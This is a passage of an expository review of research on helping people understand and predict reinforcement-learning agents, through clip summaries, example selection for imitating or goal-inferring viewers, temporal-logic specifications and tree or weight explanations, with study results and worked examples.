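In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether saliency maps improve video summaries. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for the ordinary score, one only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They then divided 133 people into four groups, which saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random clips, with or without green saliency maps.

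The choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. Without maps, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the better agent in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, while people who saw random clips managed 1.6, close to the 1.5 expected from guessing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also helped people identify the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Adding saliency maps made no statistically significant difference to any of these results, though there were signs that they helped people compare agents from random clips and describe the agents' strategies in writing after seeing HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

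Most viewers didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Some found them useless, and one didn't know whether it was better for an AI to look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area. The video format may be part of the reason, since a moving patch of colour is hard to follow. Viewers also have to work out much that the maps don't show. Someone who knows that the delivery robot reacts to the floor still has to learn whether a wet floor makes it slow down or turn round.

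### Showing where two agents disagree

Separate summaries of two agents can be nearly identical even when the agents behave differently. Suppose two delivery robots both stop for people and recharge at 4 percent, but only one avoids wet floors. HIGHLIGHTS may fill both summaries with people and low batteries. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) developed an algorithm that selects situations where the two agents would act differently.

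One agent plays while the algorithm checks what the other would do in each situation. When they disagree, the algorithm lets the second agent continue alone for a few steps, records the result, and returns the agent to the point of disagreement. It ranks the disagreements by how much the two outcomes differ in value, which it calculates by putting both agents' estimates on a common scale and adding them. The agents also swap roles, because the one playing determines which situations arise. Viewers see the highest-ranked disagreements with both agents on screen.

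Amitai and Amir tested this with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. The best agent scored about 110,000 points on average and the others 50,000 and 55,000, but people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries still struggled to pick the better one. Their explanations suggest that they were misled by a single clip of the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive. People who saw disagreements did better on all three pairs of agents but were not significantly more confident.

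The advantage was smaller in a second study, where 45 people judged which of two simulated cars had more of a trait, such as keeping its distance from others. Disagreement summaries were clearly better for only one of the two pairs of cars. Much of that difference arose because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one car happened to show it in the bottom lane. Disagreement summaries can also mislead, as when some clips made a car that normally kept its distance seem less considerate by showing it driving fast in an empty lane.

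These methods also need a set of distinct actions to compare, such as left and right. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes a way to contrast robots without this restriction, by measuring how far their behaviour diverges.

### How selected clips mislead

A method of choosing clips that represents one agent accurately can misrepresent another. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared 11 such methods, using clips of three Frogger agents. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it was too cautious on the road. The third had such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never tried to cross. Sequeira and Gervasio analysed answers from 77 people, who believed they were watching human players.

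The table gives the distance between where people said each agent spent its time and where it actually spent it. A distance of 0 means the two match, and 1 means they differ as much as possible.

| Moments in the clips | Good player | Overcautious player | Player that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable for the agent | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Unfavourable for the agent | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
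| Agent's choice of action varied most | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Most frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

Each of these selections gave people a poor idea of at least one agent. When the clips showed only unfavourable or only rare moments, people tended to think that all three agents failed equally. A mixture of frequent and rare moments worked better overall. But a summary of six clips, each of a different kind, often misled people about the agents' abilities, perhaps because half of the clips showed rare or uncertain moments. None of the 11 selections revealed the main problem with the agent that avoided water, which was that it would not jump onto the logs. People thought it needed practice everywhere. People's confidence hardly depended on which clips they had seen.

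HIGHLIGHTS selects atypical clips by design. If all five clips show the delivery robot close to a person, the viewer learns little about what it does in an empty corridor, where it may spend most of the day. The viewer may also think that close encounters are common. Amir and Amir propose that a summary should convey how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give a single event too much or too little weight.

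A more serious problem is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own value estimates, which may be wrong in the situations where the agent fails. If training never penalised the robot for blocking a fire door, its Q-values in front of the door might be 10 for stopping, 9 for driving on and 8 for turning back. The importance would then be only 2, less than in the routine corridor scene, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave the situation out however often it occurred. Random clips might show it.

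Amir and Amir recognise that a weak agent may fail to identify the situations that people consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. This would help only if some of the agents had learned about fire doors. A disagreement summary has a similar weakness, because it would leave out the fire door if both robots blocked it. The Pong study suggests that viewers often won't notice the omission. An engineer who knows about fire doors could add a clip of one, but a failure nobody has thought of would still be missing.

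### From comparing agents to predicting them

A viewer can match a summary to a video, or choose the better of two agents, without being able to predict an agent's next move. To choose the better Pac-Man agent, they may only need to see one eat ghosts and the other get caught. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that people rated selected game situations as clearer and more satisfying than a decision tree, but such ratings don't measure whether the situations helped them predict the agent. Amir and Amir suggested that later studies measure how well people predict an agent's actions. Lage and colleagues did so, with examples chosen using a model of how the viewer generalises.

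Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, came closer to a prediction test. They studied agents that face new conditions after training. Their agent learned to reach a goal in a simple world of four connected rooms and always started training in the same room. Even carefully selected clips from training never showed the room where the test would begin, so the researchers used a second program to steer the agent to unfamiliar places, then let the agent take over and recorded what it did.

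Each person watched ten clips and answered ten questions about the agent in new starting positions. In one task, they saw the start of a scene and picked which of three videos showed what the agent really did next. In the other, they predicted whether the agent would reach the goal.

| Clips | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
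| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar places | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would pick the right continuation 33 percent of the time, and people who saw random clips or critical states did far worse. They had watched the agent succeed from its usual room, but it typically failed from the new one. One of the two wrong videos showed a successful run, which someone who expected the agent to keep succeeding would choose. Frost and colleagues noticed that many people assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. The clips from unfamiliar places appear to have prevented this mistake, but they did not raise accuracy much above chance. With only ten people per group, the exact percentages are uncertain.

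The differences in the second task were small enough to be due to chance. Each of the task's two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who ignored the clips and always predicted failure would have been right about 75 percent of the time, more often than any of the three groups.

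## Predicting unseen actions from twelve or twenty-four examples

Lage and colleagues tested how well people predict an agent's next action in two tasks. In one, an agent reads six blood measurements from a simulated HIV patient and gives drug A, drug B, both or neither. In the other, an agent on a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles moves up, down, left or right, or stops. Each of the five colours has a different reward, from −100 to 100.

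People saw 12 examples of treatments or 24 examples of moves. Lage and colleagues picked the examples that would best teach a viewer, according to one of two models of how people generalise, whereas HIGHLIGHTS picks important moments.

### A viewer who copies and a viewer who infers goals

The first model is imitation learning, in which the viewer predicts whatever the agent did in similar situations. The idea comes partly from exemplar theory, and similar cases again count for more. In a situation s that the summary leaves out, the probability of action a is an average over all the other situations s′, weighted by their similarity v to s:

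P(a | s) = Σ v(s, s′) × P(a | s′) ÷ Σ v(s, s′).

Unlike in the context model, some of those other situations are also missing from the summary, so an action can spread from an example to a distant situation through a chain of intermediate ones.

The second model is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward would explain an agent's actions. The model assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a tile. It looks for weights with which a planner would reach the same features, on average, as the agent did in the examples. To predict an action in a new situation, the viewer plans as if pursuing that reward.

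A viewer who predicts by copying the agent's earlier actions needs an example that resembles the new case. Inferring the agent's goals can work without a similar example, but the viewer has to know what each action leads to. Those outcomes are easy to know on a grid and hard to know when the actions are drugs and the results are blood measurements.

### How each model selects examples

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training examples that lead a known learner to a known answer. Here the learner is the viewer and the answer is the agent's policy. The aim is to find the set of at most k examples from which the viewer would reconstruct the policy most accurately.

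For a viewer who copies, the algorithm builds the summary one example at a time. It tries each candidate, recalculates the viewer's predictions for all the situations not yet in the summary, and keeps the candidate that leaves the fewest errors.

For a viewer who infers goals, it looks for examples that narrow down the reward. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, illustrate this with a robot that avoids mud, and the same numbers work for the delivery robot and its wet floors. Suppose each step costs the robot 1 and each wet tile costs 3. The viewer knows that both are costly but not how costly a wet tile is. Two clips help:

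1. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid one wet tile, so a wet tile costs at least as much as two steps.
2. The robot crosses one wet tile to save four extra steps, so a wet tile costs at most as much as four steps.

In general, if μ lists the features that the robot accumulates along a route and w lists their weights, each clip gives an inequality:

w · (μ of the chosen route − μ of the rejected route) ≥ 0.

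The algorithm works out the inequalities that the whole policy implies, then picks clips until they cover all the inequalities or the summary is full. It fills any remaining places at random.

Suppose the robot comes to three wet tiles in a row, which it can avoid with four extra steps. The three tiles carry a total penalty of between 6 and 12, so a viewer who inferred the reward will correctly predict a detour. A viewer who copies may pick the second clip as the closest match, because it has the same four-step detour, and wrongly predict that the robot will cross. This viewer also has nothing to copy from the two clips when the battery is low.

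A summary for copying has the opposite weakness. If most of the situations are dry corridors, the algorithm may choose mostly dry corridors as examples. The robot takes the shortest route down a dry corridor whatever the penalty for a wet tile, so someone trying to infer that penalty learns nothing from these examples.

### What 147 people predicted

Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online and gave each one summary for one task. The summary stayed on screen while they made three practice predictions and then nine scored ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of simulated viewers who answered the same nine questions.

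| Task | Summary selected for | Simulated viewer who copies | Simulated viewer who infers goals | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% | 25% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring goals | 33% | 78% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% | 20% |
| Gridworld | Inferring goals | 11% | 100% | 37% | 20% |

The simulated viewers did far better with the summary that matched them. The matching summary was also usually the best in the researchers' larger simulations, which included a version of Pac-Man.

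In the HIV task, people got about one more answer right out of nine with the similarity-based summary, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also fits how people later said they had decided. 78 percent described some kind of similarity, such as looking for the patient whose graph was closest, and only one person described a goal.

The size of this advantage is uncertain, because everyone in a group saw the same summary and answered the same nine questions. Lage and colleagues chose both so that a simulated viewer would do well with the matching summary and badly with the other. Over all the situations missing from the HIV summaries, the simulated viewer that copies was right 89 percent of the time with the matching summary and 76 percent with the other. On the nine test questions, the gap was 34 points. People's disadvantage with the goal-based summary may therefore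 be smaller in ordinary situations.

The two summaries also differed in layout. The similarity-based one showed 12 separate patient states, while the goal-based one showed four sequences of three consecutive states. The states within a sequence are probably alike, so the goal-based summary would offer less variety to copy from.

In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no detectable difference to accuracy, but how people described their reasoning was much more informative. The 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the 11 who described copying. The rest gave descriptions too vague to classify, and the overall averages imply that they also scored about 27 percent. Most of the success in this task therefore came from the 20 people who described a goal.

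Most of those 20 had noticed that the agent heads for blue tiles. One, who had seen only examples, summarized the rule as "The agent chooses the shortest path to the nearest blue square," which covers every tile on the grid. Copying the examples works badly here because the right move from a red tile depends on where the nearest blue tile is, so the agent may go left from one red tile and up from another.

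The summaries did not determine how people reasoned. Eight of the 20 people who inferred goals had seen the summary meant for copying. In the HIV task, about 20 of the 35 people with the goal-based summary said they had matched graphs or looked for similar cases. An engineer who selects examples to reveal an agent's goals can't assume that readers will look for them.

### Did inferring the goal cause the better predictions?

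The comparison between 66 and 27 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose their own strategies. Someone who searched for a goal and failed to find one might have written that they "tried to find a pattern", which is too vague to count as goal inference. The 66 percent would then partly reflect success at finding the goal rather than the benefit of looking for it. Careful participants may also have both predicted better and described their reasoning more clearly.

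The groups were small, and classifying the answers took some judgement. One researcher coded them and another checked the codes. The main analysis includes 11 people classified as copying, but the full list of answers includes 14. An experiment could settle the question by telling some people to work out what the agent wants and others to find the closest example.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 25 people explained their reasoning each time they predicted a robot's route during training. Fifteen reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and they did better than most of the others on later tests. One of them described "testing my theory of green's value". Only two people mainly copied the examples, so the study provides little evidence about how well copying works.

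Even the successful people in the gridworld fell well short of the simulated viewer, which got every question right with the goal-based summary. One reason is that people paid attention to different features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions stated that it used only the colours of the tiles. In the HIV task, some people compared the heights of individual bars and others compared the overall shape of the graph. Two patients can be similar by one of these standards and different by the other, so even for someone who predicts by copying similar examples, an algorithm may choose the wrong ones if it measures similarity differently from that person.

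Lage and colleagues suggest that people copy more in unfamiliar tasks. *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* offers a related explanation, proposing that people who learn by watching others switch between copying actions and inferring goals, depending on which has been predicting more reliably. Someone who can't foresee how a drug will change six blood measurements would then have good reason to copy. People may also prefer one strategy regardless of its reliability. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* describes a model with a separate term for each person's bias towards inferring goals.

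Lage and colleagues did not ask participants how confident they were in each prediction. Several admitted guessing, but there is no way to tell whether the others knew how often they were wrong.

### Driving clips that reveal what a car values

The idea of choosing examples for a viewer who infers goals came from earlier work on self-driving cars. On an empty road, an aggressive car and a cautious one both stay in their lane at the speed limit, so a clip of either reveals little about its priorities. A clip of a car cutting in front of another is more informative. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) simulated a car that weighs its distance from other traffic against smooth driving and progress towards its goal, with 21,216 motorway situations to choose clips from.

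A viewer who reasoned perfectly would need only one clip, because in one situation every other set of priorities would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried five models of a less exact viewer. In the most successful model, the viewer rules out a set of priorities only if it would have led to a path far from the one in the clip.

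After training, people saw six new situations with four possible paths in each, picked the path that best matched the car's style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score for each answer was the confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong. Of the 191 people in this experiment, 161 passed an attention check.

This score penalises confident errors but, unlike the Brier score, doesn't reward calibration. If someone states confidence c and has a probability q of being right, the expected score is c × (2q − 1), so answering 7 gives the highest expected score whenever q is above one half. Someone who gets four of six right scores 14 by always answering 7 and 10 by always answering 5.

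People who saw clips chosen with the best of the five models scored higher than those who saw the single clip, but not reliably higher than those who saw clips of eight random situations. The researchers singled out that model because it had done best, so luck may account for part of the gain over the single clip.

A merging car can speed up and go in front of another car or slow down and go behind it. People who had seen the car do only one of these tended to expect it every time. When the situation called for the other manoeuvre, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Performance was closely related to whether people had seen the relevant manoeuvre or only its opposite, but hardly related to the number of clips (a correlation of 0.03).

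Huang and colleagues then added clips until people had seen every type of manoeuvre. Combined with the best model of the viewer, this beat the random clips, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random clips that covered every manoeuvre did not reliably beat the original random set.

A viewer who only inferred the car's priorities would not need to see both manoeuvres, since the right priorities predict when the car does each. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may also copy actions directly, or first guess the type of manoeuvre and then the exact path. If so, an overseer who sees the delivery robot wait for a lift three times may expect it to wait even when the stairs are quicker. One clip of it taking the stairs may help the overseer more than a fourth clip of it waiting.

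### Fitting the examples to one person

If people reason differently, an algorithm could test each viewer and use the answers to choose the next example. Lee and colleagues built a system like this for people who infer a robot's goals. It keeps a large set of guesses about what the viewer believes the robot values, and updates them after every demonstration and every test answer. If the viewer sends the robot through mud that it would avoid, the system shows the correct route, then another demonstration of how strongly the robot avoids mud, then another test.

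The study's 206 participants learned about two robots and then predicted complete routes in six new layouts for each. Lee and colleagues measured regret, which is how much worse the predicted route is than the best one by the robot's own standards. Average regret was 0.24 for people taught by the full system, 43 percent lower than the 0.42 for people who saw a fixed series of demonstrations. Most of the reduction came from the harder task, in which the robot could ride a skateboard.

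The full system gave people both practice at making predictions and examples that suited them, so either could explain the gain. A third group took tests and received corrections but saw no extra demonstrations. Their average regret was 0.29, which was not reliably different from that of either other group. All three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, even though the full system had improved people's predictions.

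This system still assumes that everyone infers goals and that people differ only in their beliefs about those goals. The experimenters told participants which features mattered, which made inferring goals easier than it would be for an overseer who has to discover those features. The method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) likewise chooses demonstrations based on what the viewer already believes.

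Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, make a weaker assumption. Their system starts with a list of complete policies that the viewer might have in mind. It asks the viewer what the robot will do in a few situations, estimates how strongly the viewer believes in each policy, and picks examples that should shift belief towards the true one. In a trial with 30 students, both groups answered these questions, but only one received examples based on its answers. Both groups also had to rank the robot's objectives and remove false ones. On this task, the group with personalised examples scored 86 percent against 71 for a robot that navigates a room, and 88 against 77 for a rescue robot. That group also scored higher on questions about single actions, but Qian and colleagues report a significant improvement only for the questions about objectives.

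In a preliminary study, the same researchers told 33 people a robot's objective in words. The first robot's objective was to go to the closest door but avoid door 4. People predicted its next action correctly in about 6 of 12 situations, where guessing among five actions would get 2.4 right. For the rescue robot, whose description listed its jobs in order, they got about 9 of 12. Some of these online participants may not have been paying attention. But the first robot also had to face the door before entering, and it moved forward before turning whenever it needed to do both, so someone could know exactly where it was going and still predict the wrong next action.

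## Checking a robot's plans against formal rules

An objective stated in words can leave out details, such as whether a robot turns before it drives. A formal specification states in mathematical logic which behaviour a system may produce, and it has exactly one meaning. Engineers have often called such specifications interpretable for this reason. Siu and colleagues looked for evidence in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when. Three of the papers cited supporting research on people, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. The capture-the-flag experiment was meant to provide that missing test.

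### A rule in signal temporal logic

The experiment used signal temporal logic, which makes statements about measured quantities, such as a distance, over periods of time. Two of its operators are enough for a simple rule:

- G[a, b](condition) means that the condition holds at every step from a to b. The G stands for "globally".
- F[a, b](condition) means that the condition holds at one or more steps from a to b. The F stands for "finally".

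Take an invented game in which a blue robot starts at home and must fetch a flag seven squares away. It moves at most one square per step and picks up the flag by reaching it. It wins if it brings the flag home by step 20 and never comes within one square of a red robot, which stands still, far from the shortest route. The blue robot follows this rule, where ∧ means "and":

F[0, 10](at the flag) ∧ F[0, 20](at home) ∧ G[0, 20](more than one square from the red robot).

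Under this rule, the robot must reach the flag by step 10, be at home at some point by step 20, and always keep its distance from the red robot. The reader has to judge whether every plan that obeys the rule wins.

| Plan | Obeys the rule | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the flag, then straight home | Yes | Yes |
| Go to the flag and stay there | Yes | No |
| Go to the flag by a route next to the red robot, then home | No | No |

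The second plan obeys the rule because the robot was at home at step 0, before it set out, so the rule allows a loss. Changing F[0, 20] to F[10, 20] would fix the rule, because the robot would then have to be home after visiting the flag. If the flag were 12 squares away, no plan could obey either version. People in the experiment chose between the same three verdicts: the rule guarantees a win, it allows a loss, or no plan can obey it.

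### Accepting rules that allow a loss

Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited specialists in formal methods by email. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 combinations of a starting position and a rule. The rules were short (17 to 49 symbols) and appeared as a raw formula, as indented English or as a decision tree.

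People were right 45 percent of the time on average, give or take about five points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between people. That is clearly better than random guessing, which would get a third right, but no better than calling every rule valid, which would get 50 percent. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the three formats, although people tended to prefer the English afterwards. The English version had no unfamiliar symbols, so they can't be the whole problem.

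Many people came close to calling every rule valid. They were right more often than wrong on rules that guaranteed a win, by 0.8 standard deviations, and wrong more often than right on rules that allowed a loss, by 1.1. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented game, a reader who thinks of the first plan in the table would stop there and accept the rule. People may instead avoid the extra effort of thinking about negative cases. An overseer who accepts every rule will usually be right if most rules are valid, but will catch none of the invalid ones.

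The same bias appears in data from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which Siu and colleagues reanalysed. Students and researchers who already knew a related logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better at this easier task, which had two possible answers and only one sequence to check. But they had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula, and in one of the three reanalysed rounds they were not reliably right more often than wrong on those sequences.

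People were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations), so their confidence was almost useless for spotting mistakes. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and their confidence did not detectably differ between right and wrong answers. Thirteen people are too few to rule out a small difference, but a small difference would be of little use to an overseer deciding which judgements to recheck. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with better scores (0.28).

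Siu told MIT News (2023) that even specialists don't normally learn to check rules this way. Their training may have taught them the notation, and so made them confident, without giving them much practice at finding loopholes.

### Drawing plans before answering

If people accept bad rules because they stop at the first winning plan, making them explore further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Still Tricky Logic* using active learning, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. Each of their 55 participants judged ten rules as valid or invalid for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going next to a red player.

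Two groups had to draw plans on the screen before answering. They could answer "valid" only after drawing three plans that obeyed the rule and won, and "invalid" only after drawing one that obeyed the rule and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rule. A control group answered without drawing anything.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Average time |
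|---|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 13 points | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 16 points | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 16 points | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Each group had 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded eight who had given up, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. Still, drawing took people about twice as long and did not bring them near the accuracy that a safety check would need.

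The drawings help to explain why. Without feedback, 34 percent of the plans that people drew broke the rule. People who wrongly accepted an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed it than people who rejected it. An invalid rule may permit many winning plans, and someone can draw three of them without learning about the losing plans it also permits. Some of the people who rejected an invalid rule had apparently drawn a losing plan that the rule forbade, so they reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

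Confidence again did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

The overall accuracies of 45 percent in 2023 and 65 percent in 2024 aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests. People scored 12 points above random guessing in 2023, when there were three possible answers, and 15 points above it in 2024, when there were two. If a rule allowed a loss, someone who thought that no plan could satisfy it was marked wrong in the first study but would have been marked right in the second, where both answers counted as "invalid". The second study also used a different game and left out people who made little effort, although its rules were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. Drawing plans can't explain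 the higher figure, because the group that drew nothing scored 62 percent.

The affirmation bias did not clearly recur in the 2024 study either. Accuracy did not differ detectably between valid and invalid rules. The bias may be weaker when people have only two answers to choose from, or ten rules per person may be too few to detect it.

### One losing plan among everything permitted

An overseer may be able to apply an exact rule to one situation and still be unable to tell whether to approve it, because approval requires being sure that every plan the rule permits will win. Checking a few winning plans isn't enough, since a single losing plan among the rest would disprove this. If a robot can move in four directions or stay where it is, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. Even after removing those that leave the grid or break the rule, too many remain for anyone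 to check one by one.

A reader can do better by looking for what the rule leaves open. One participant in the 2024 study imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and checked whether the rule allowed it. If it didn't, the robot could lose only by running out of time, so the participant checked that next. The participant therefore had two questions to answer instead of an endless search. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

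The loophole in the invented game also depends on the robot starting at home, which the rule doesn't state. A reader could understand every symbol and still miss the loophole. This is consistent with an earlier study of students in a course on specifications. According to Siu and colleagues, the students interpreted symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, logical implications 79 percent and incomplete operations 63 percent, so they did worse as the questions required more reasoning.

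### Following a tree or adding up weights

Format seems to matter more when people only have to apply a rule to a given situation. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a test in which 231 people watched short clips of a simulated car on a motorway and chose its next actions from five options, first without help and then with a description of the car's policy. People given a decision tree predicted more actions correctly than those given ordinary or simplified English. However, people with little experience of computer science did better with the simplified English, and people in general rated it more useful than the tree.

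In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Given a decision tree, students started at the top, compared one attribute with its threshold, followed the matching branch and repeated this until they reached an answer. One student noted that the alcohol value of 13 was above 11, checked the vinegar taint, then the sulphates, and arrived at "Type 2".

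The other explanation was a list of weights. Each attribute has a number, and the reader multiplies each attribute by its number and adds up the results. For the delivery robot, such a list might be

score = 40 × (people within five metres) + 30 × (1 if the floor is wet, otherwise 0) − (battery percentage),

where the robot slows down if the score is above zero. With one person near, a dry floor and the battery at 60 percent, the score is −20 and the robot keeps its speed. On a wet floor the score is 10 and it slows down. Some students did rough arithmetic of this kind and ignored small terms. Others skipped the arithmetic, remembered only whether each attribute counted for or against an answer, and judged by eye whether its value was high. In the robot's case, that shortcut would work for a crowd on a wet floor but not for a score close to zero.

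Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people on 40 predictions each. They showed the explanation on screen for some predictions and hid it for others. The explanation matched the AI in 90 percent of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90 percent, while someone who guessed would score 50 percent.

People were right 79 percent of the time for mushrooms and 75 percent for wine when they could see the tree, but only 64 percent for both when they worked from memory, so an overseer who uses a tree should at least keep it in view. Hiding the weights made no reliable difference. Neither format was consistently better. The tree beat the weights for mushrooms when people could see the explanation (79 percent against 66), while the weights beat the tree for wine when they couldn't (72 against 64). The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so these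 figures describe only people who could already read the explanations.

People did worse when they had to change one attribute so that the AI would give the other answer. For wine, they succeeded 27 percent of the time with trees and 44 percent with weights. This task is closer to checking a formal rule, because people have to search for a case with a different outcome. But some of the failures happened because the tree's thresholds for wine didn't closely match the points where the AI changed its answer.

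A person can also follow a decision tree without understanding the agent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, gave 50 people a tree that imitates a trained Pac-Man agent and asked which action the agent would choose. One path through the tree checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at "action 7". The features have no names because a neural network produced them. A person can reach the right answer by comparing numbers, without knowing whether a ghost is nearby.

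The test also scored people against the tree's output, which can differ from the behavior of the agent it imitates. In a simulated moon landing, a tree's output matched one agent's in 78 percent of situations, so a reader who followed the tree perfectly would still mispredict the agent in the other 22 percent. When the tree controlled the lander, it scored less than half as much as the agent. The 78 percent figure is for the full tree, but the version printed for readers stops after three levels.

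In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) developed automatic measures to estimate, without recruiting people, how easily a person can work out a policy's actions. They found that no type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance across tasks. These measures still need to be tested with human readers. In the capture-the-flag experiment, neither the length of a rule nor how deeply its parts were nested detectably predicted people's accuracy, though all the rules were fairly simple.

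### What a machine can check

Software routinely does the kind of search that people fail at. Because a formal rule has one exact meaning, a program called a model checker can prove whether a modelled system can do something. In the invented game, it could find the plan in which the robot stays at the flag. Engineers developed formal specifications for this kind of checking, and the poor results with human readers are not evidence against that use.

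Software can also build a plan directly from the rule. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that translates a spoken-style instruction into a temporal logic formula and then constructs behaviour that satisfies the formula. This guarantees that the robot will do what the instruction says only if the translation is correct, the words are matched to the right objects, and the model of what the robot's actions do is accurate. A planner could follow the faulty flag rule correctly and still produce a plan in which the robot never comes home, so a person still has to check that the rule expresses what they want.

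Mistakes can enter at several points before that check. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), engineers write rules directly, translate them from ordinary language (increasingly with language models), or have software learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour. A learned rule can be precise and still be wrong about situations missing from the examples. People also make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Siu and colleagues note that participants in a study by Greenman and colleagues had more misconceptions when translating English into logic than when translating logic into English.

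A model checker also needs a formal definition of success. Winning a game is easy to define, but Hurley and colleagues used it as a substitute for aims that are harder to write down, such as watching out for cyclists. For such aims, they suggest that software could find borderline plans and show them to a person. Signal temporal logic makes this possible because it can measure the margin by which a plan satisfies a rule. If the rule is that the delivery robot always stays more than two metres from people, the margin is the smallest distance in the plan minus two metres. A plan in which the robot comes no closer than 2.1 metres to anyone has a margin of 0.1 metres.

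The overseer would then see the rule together with borderline examples. Neither experiment tested this combination, and it would not catch every problem. The robot that stayed at the flag, for example, obeyed its rule by about as wide a margin as the robot that won. But an overseer who watches the delivery robot pass a cleaner at full speed, 2.1 metres away, may notice that the rule limits how close the robot can get but not how fast it can move.

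## Rules and examples compared directly in two health advisers

A formal specification covers everything a robot may do, whereas many advice systems explain one decision at a time. Their users see a reason with each recommendation and learn how the system behaves from a series of such reasons. Two groups of researchers have compared rules with examples as reasons, one using a simulated adviser on insulin doses and the other using one on nutrition. Both tested whether people could predict what the adviser would recommend and whether they made better decisions with its help.

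### One insulin dose explained in two ways

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to control their blood sugar, and the right dose varies with their circumstances. For their experiments, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, invented a system that looks at three facts about a patient's day and recommends a higher or a lower dose than usual. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They wrote two kinds of explanation for it, both of which contrast the advice with the advice it might have given instead. The paper illustrates them with a day on which the temperature is 8 degrees:

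| Format | Explanation of the advice to take a lower dose |
|---|---|
| Rule | The dose is lower because it is colder than 10 degrees. If it were warmer than 30, the dose would be normal. |
| Example | A day earlier, at 7 degrees, a lower dose turned out to be right. Two months earlier, at 31 degrees, a normal dose was right. |

Readers can see from the rule where the advice changes, but they have to work it out from the examples. Even the rule doesn't cover a day at 20 degrees.

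Participants saw these two kinds of explanation for advice that followed six simple conditions. In the second experiment, the adviser used three wrong thresholds, so its advice was sometimes mistaken.

| Fact about the day | Effect on the dose | Correct threshold | Threshold of the faulty adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | Lower | More than 1 unit | Same |
| Planned exercise | Lower | More than 17 minutes | More than 20 minutes |
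| Physical health | Lower | Diarrhoea and nausea | Same |
| Sleep | Higher | Less than 6 hours | Same |
| Temperature | Higher | Above 26 °C | Above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | Higher | Above 3 on a rating scale | Above 4 |

Water, caffeine and mood also appeared in the descriptions but had no effect.

### Naming the decisive factor without predicting better

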